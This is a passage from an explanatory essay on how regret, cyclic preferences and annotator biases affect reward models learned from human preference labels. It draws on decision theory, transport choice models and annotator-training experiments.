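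This calculation assumes that the analyst already knows the utilities. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2007), in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, the working paper behind their 2010 article, measured utility and φ in two stages. They first built a sequence of prizes equally spaced in utility for each person, as in the later Rotterdam experiment on cycles. They then estimated φ one step at a time, by finding the probabilities at which a two-step gap balances a one-step gap, a three-step gap balances a two-step gap, and so on. Comparing a five-step gap directly with a one-step gap would require small probabilities, where slight errors change the estimate a lot. If a person's true answer is 3% but they say 2%, the estimate of φ(5)/φ(1) rises from 32 to 49.

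With noisy labels, the analyst could put the regret score into the logistic formula and fit the utilities and the exponent of φ together. But the answers may depend on how the analyst words the questions. In the main measurement by Bleichrodt and his colleagues, the median answers implied that a gap of two rungs counts 1.5 times as much as a gap of one, which would make φ concave there. A second set of questions gave 2.8 times, which would make it convex. The researchers suspect that people treated a guaranteed minimum in the second set as a reference point.

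Distorted probabilities can also be mistaken for a curved φ, as may have happened in Rotterdam. To tell the two apart, the analyst has to keep each option's probabilities fixed and change which results occur together. Most participants in Loewenfeld and Zheng's experiments did not respond to such changes, so φ may not be curved for many annotators.

### Letting preferences cycle

Giving each answer a single score rules out cycles, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out, so some researchers drop that assumption. The general preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives each answer a list of numbers and uses the lists to calculate a score for each pair. The score changes sign when the answers swap places. In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle, and its score against another answer is the sine of the angle between them. Three answers spaced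 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each beats the next by 0.87. With 2k numbers per answer, the model can reproduce any such set of pairwise scores among k answers.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces these models to skew-symmetric bilinear utility, the general form of regret theory that Fishburn studied. The models can therefore represent a regret-sensitive annotator, but they fit cycles equally well when disagreement between annotators causes them. They also have no separate terms for utilities and φ, so they do not specify how a preference should change when the odds change.

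Without single scores, it is less obvious what the trained policy should do. The usual approach uses the preference probabilities to define a game in which two players each choose an answer and the one the annotator prefers wins. The recommended policy is an equilibrium of this game, which is a lottery over answers that no other answer beats more than half the time. For the original A, B and C, the even lottery is an equilibrium.

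This policy can be worse than the one from the logistic model. Suppose we again improve B by adding 0.1 to each of its payoffs. An annotator with a squared φ and logistic errors picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 72% and C over A 66%. In equilibrium, the policy picks each option in proportion to how far the preference between the other two is from 50%, so it picks A 46% of the time and B only 34%. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the logistic model ranks B first, so a policy trained on it always picks B.

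An analyst may not have to choose between the two models. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits preferences into a linear part, which single scores can reproduce, and a cyclic part. Here the log-odds are 0.40 for A over B, 0.93 for B over C and 0.67 for C over A. The cyclic part is their average, 0.66, and subtracting it leaves B ahead of both A and C by 0.27. The analyst could train the policy on the linear part and treat a large cyclic part as a warning that annotators are not following the model.

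### Random regret minimization

Transport researchers have their own regret model, which explains choices such as those between a fast, expensive route and a slow, cheap one. Chorus (2010), in *A New Model of Random Regret Minimization*, assumes that a traveller compares each option with every other option on every attribute. The regret of option i is the sum, over the other options j and the attributes m, of

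ln(1 + exp(β_m(x_jm − x_im)))

where x_im is the value of attribute m for option i and β_m is the weight of that attribute. Each term is close to zero if option i is much better on the attribute, and grows almost in proportion to the shortfall if it is much worse. The negative of the total regret is the score in a logit model. "Random" refers to the error term, since the outcomes themselves can be certain.

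With two options, the model reduces exactly to ordinary logit. If option j leads on an attribute by a weighted difference of d, that attribute adds ln(1 + exp(d)) to the regret of option i and ln(1 + exp(−d)) to the regret of option j. The difference between these terms is d, so only the weighted sum of attribute differences affects the choice. An analyst therefore cannot tell from pairwise labels whether annotators follow this model, and would need choices among three or more options, or rankings of them.

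Suppose three answers score (0, 4), (4, 0) and (2, 2) for accuracy and clarity, and both weights are 1. Ordinary logit gives each answer a one in three chance of being chosen, while random regret minimization gives the balanced answer a 75% chance because it is never more than two points behind on either attribute. If only two of the answers are available, both models predict an even split. Marketing researchers have often observed this preference for compromises.

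The regret model's advantage is small. It fitted better than logit in three of Chorus's four sets of travel choices. In one of these, it gave people's actual choices an average probability of 0.564 in held-out data, compared with 0.558 for logit. Chorus, van Cranenburgh and Dekker (2014), in *Random Regret Minimization for consumer choice research*, reviewed 43 comparisons and found that regret models and hybrids did better in most of them, again by small margins. Even so, the models' forecasts, such as market shares, often differed considerably.

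Chorus's *A Generalized Random Regret Minimization Model* replaces the constant 1 in the formula with a regret weight. Depending on the weight, the model becomes ordinary logit, random regret minimization or a mixture of the two, so an analyst with rankings of several answers would not have to assume regret in advance. The original regret model works poorly with a "none of these" option, which has no attributes to compare, and a "can't tell" button would cause the same problem.

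### Values or biases

More data and more flexible models do not by themselves separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", a rule that turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases. They prove that every possible reward function is compatible with a person's behaviour, given a suitable planner, even if the analyst knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

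Suppose an annotator always picks hedged answers over confident ones. Their labels are consistent with four explanations. The annotator may value accurate answers but be averse to regret, or they may be perfectly rational and value hedging for its own sake. They may also want confident answers and always choose the opposite of what they want, or have no preferences and simply label that way.

Researchers often resolve such ambiguity by favouring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help, because the last three explanations are among the simplest. A short program can construct each of them directly from the behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost no complexity, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its negative. They also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of human biases is probably much more complex,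 since it has to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The two-stage measurement of φ avoids the problem only by making assumptions, for example that a prize has the same utility in every question and that people use the stated probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair", because a few modest assumptions combined with enough data may be sufficient. People regularly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that do not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit a person's systematic errors.

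Another argument for modelling biases is more optimistic. Dandekar and colleagues cite research by Chan and others showing that human irrationality can help an analyst infer a reward, as long as the analyst models it correctly. But this does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's point that behaviour alone cannot show which model is correct.

### Bringing annotators closer to the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit a preference model instead of making the model more complex. They showed people the quantity the model uses, trained them to calculate it, or reworded the question. The table shows the results in deterministic tasks. The last column shows whether rewards learned from these people's labels led to near-optimal behaviour more often than rewards learned from the control group's labels.

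| Change to the task | Target model | People (changed/control) | Labels closer to target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display each segment's score | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| | Regret | 43/42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Train people, same task | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, worse |
| | Regret | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Train people, new game | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
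| | Regret | 10/10 | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9/9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| | Regret | 9/9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

Displaying the scores worked even though nobody told people to use them. But calculating a score requires the true reward function, which is what the labels are collected to learn, so this experiment shows only that people's choices can be influenced.

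Training is more practical. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to calculate partial return or regret, showed them a worked example and had them practise with feedback. They also changed the wording of the question in each trained group, so training may not account for the whole effect. Training in partial return made labels fit that model better but led to worse learned rewards, which they attribute to the model's problems with identifiability.

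Regret training did not carry over to the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired participants out, and they did report more trouble focusing than participants trained in partial return. The control group's choices also already fitted the regret model fairly well, which left less room for improvement. The researchers suggest training people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic.

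In the rewording experiment, the question aimed at partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" Only this wording had a significant effect, and the effect was small.

The evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The tests compared individual labels, but each group had only nine or ten people, who each gave dozens of labels, so there was much less independent evidence than the number of labels implies. The researchers also judged the learned rewards by inspecting graphs, without a statistical test.

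Another limitation of the regret training is that it taught people to calculate the change in expected return. In a task that involves chance, this would teach them to favor lucky outcomes. An analyst who then fitted the advantage-based model would create the mismatch that the training was supposed to remove.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting separate sets of labels under different models. For example, annotators judging by partial return would prefer winning a lottery to losing it, but when judging by regret they would consider buying the ticket a mistake. In the earlier choice between a safe 0 and an even chance of a prize or a loss of 10, the partial-return labels show that the prize is worth more than 0. If the regret labels favour the safe action, the prize must also be worth less than 10.

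### Showing more results and the agent's real behaviour

Luck distorts labels partly because each clip shows only one result. This is why annotators favoured the gamble that usually wins 1 but loses 100 one time in ten. If they saw several independent results and judged by the average, one loss would usually be enough to make them prefer the sure 0. They would see at least one loss 52% of the time with seven results, and 90% of the time with 22.

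Rare disasters make this approach impractical. If the chance of a loss were one in a thousand, annotators would need to see almost 700 results to have an even chance of seeing a loss. A list of possible results with their probabilities would be shorter but could introduce other biases. Lining up the two actions' results by state encourages annotators to make the comparisons that regret theory describes, and splitting a result into several entries can give it more weight. Separate lists with the same number of entries would reduce both problems, though annotators could still compare each result with the list's average, as disappointment theory assumes.

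Annotators may also need accurate information about the agent. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling them about its known limitations, or regularly showing them its current behaviour during training. They don't consider this manipulation if the examples are representative. A developer who hid the agent's failures could push annotators towards particular labels, which would undermine both their autonomy and the learned reward.

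Even representative examples could mislead, because the ideal beliefs in their theory concern the best policy training can produce, and an agent early in training may be much worse. In their simulation, a robot capable of perfect behaviour did worse when the annotator assumed it would make random errors. Showing annotators early failures could have the same effect unless they also learn how much the agent is likely to improve.

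### Whether to remove regret

Bleichrodt and his colleagues wanted to measure regret partly so that analysts could remove its effect. On this view, advice should rest on utility, the rational part of a person's preferences, and regret is a bias that distorts the measurement of utility. They acknowledge that this is controversial. Some theorists reject regret as a guide to choice because it produces cycles, while Loomes and Sugden, Bell, and Fishburn defended its use.

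If people suffer from regret and want to avoid it, a reward that leaves out regret omits something they care about. Asking people whether their regret is a mistake may not settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Armstrong and Mindermann connect the problem to Hume's view that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be.

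It also matters whose regret the labels reflect. An annotator compares two answers side by side, but a chatbot's user usually sees only one and cannot regret missing an answer they never knew about. Removing the annotator's comparison therefore does the user little harm. But a user who acts on a wrong medical answer may well regret not seeing a doctor, and this regret is a real consequence of the answer.

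A developer can include such regret in the reward without copying the annotator's φ. In the hedging example, the confident answer was worth 6 on average and the hedge 5. If the user's regret lowers the value of a wrong answer by 20, the confident answer's average falls to 4, so hedging is better. The confident answer is then worth giving only if its chance of being right is above about 92%, whereas an annotator with a squared φ would require 98%.

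Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. They could easily ensure this in their experiments because they gave everyone the reward function, and regret was not part of it. When annotators bring their own values, training them to ignore regret could suppress one of those values. The resulting labels would then fit the model better, but no one could tell from them that a value was missing.
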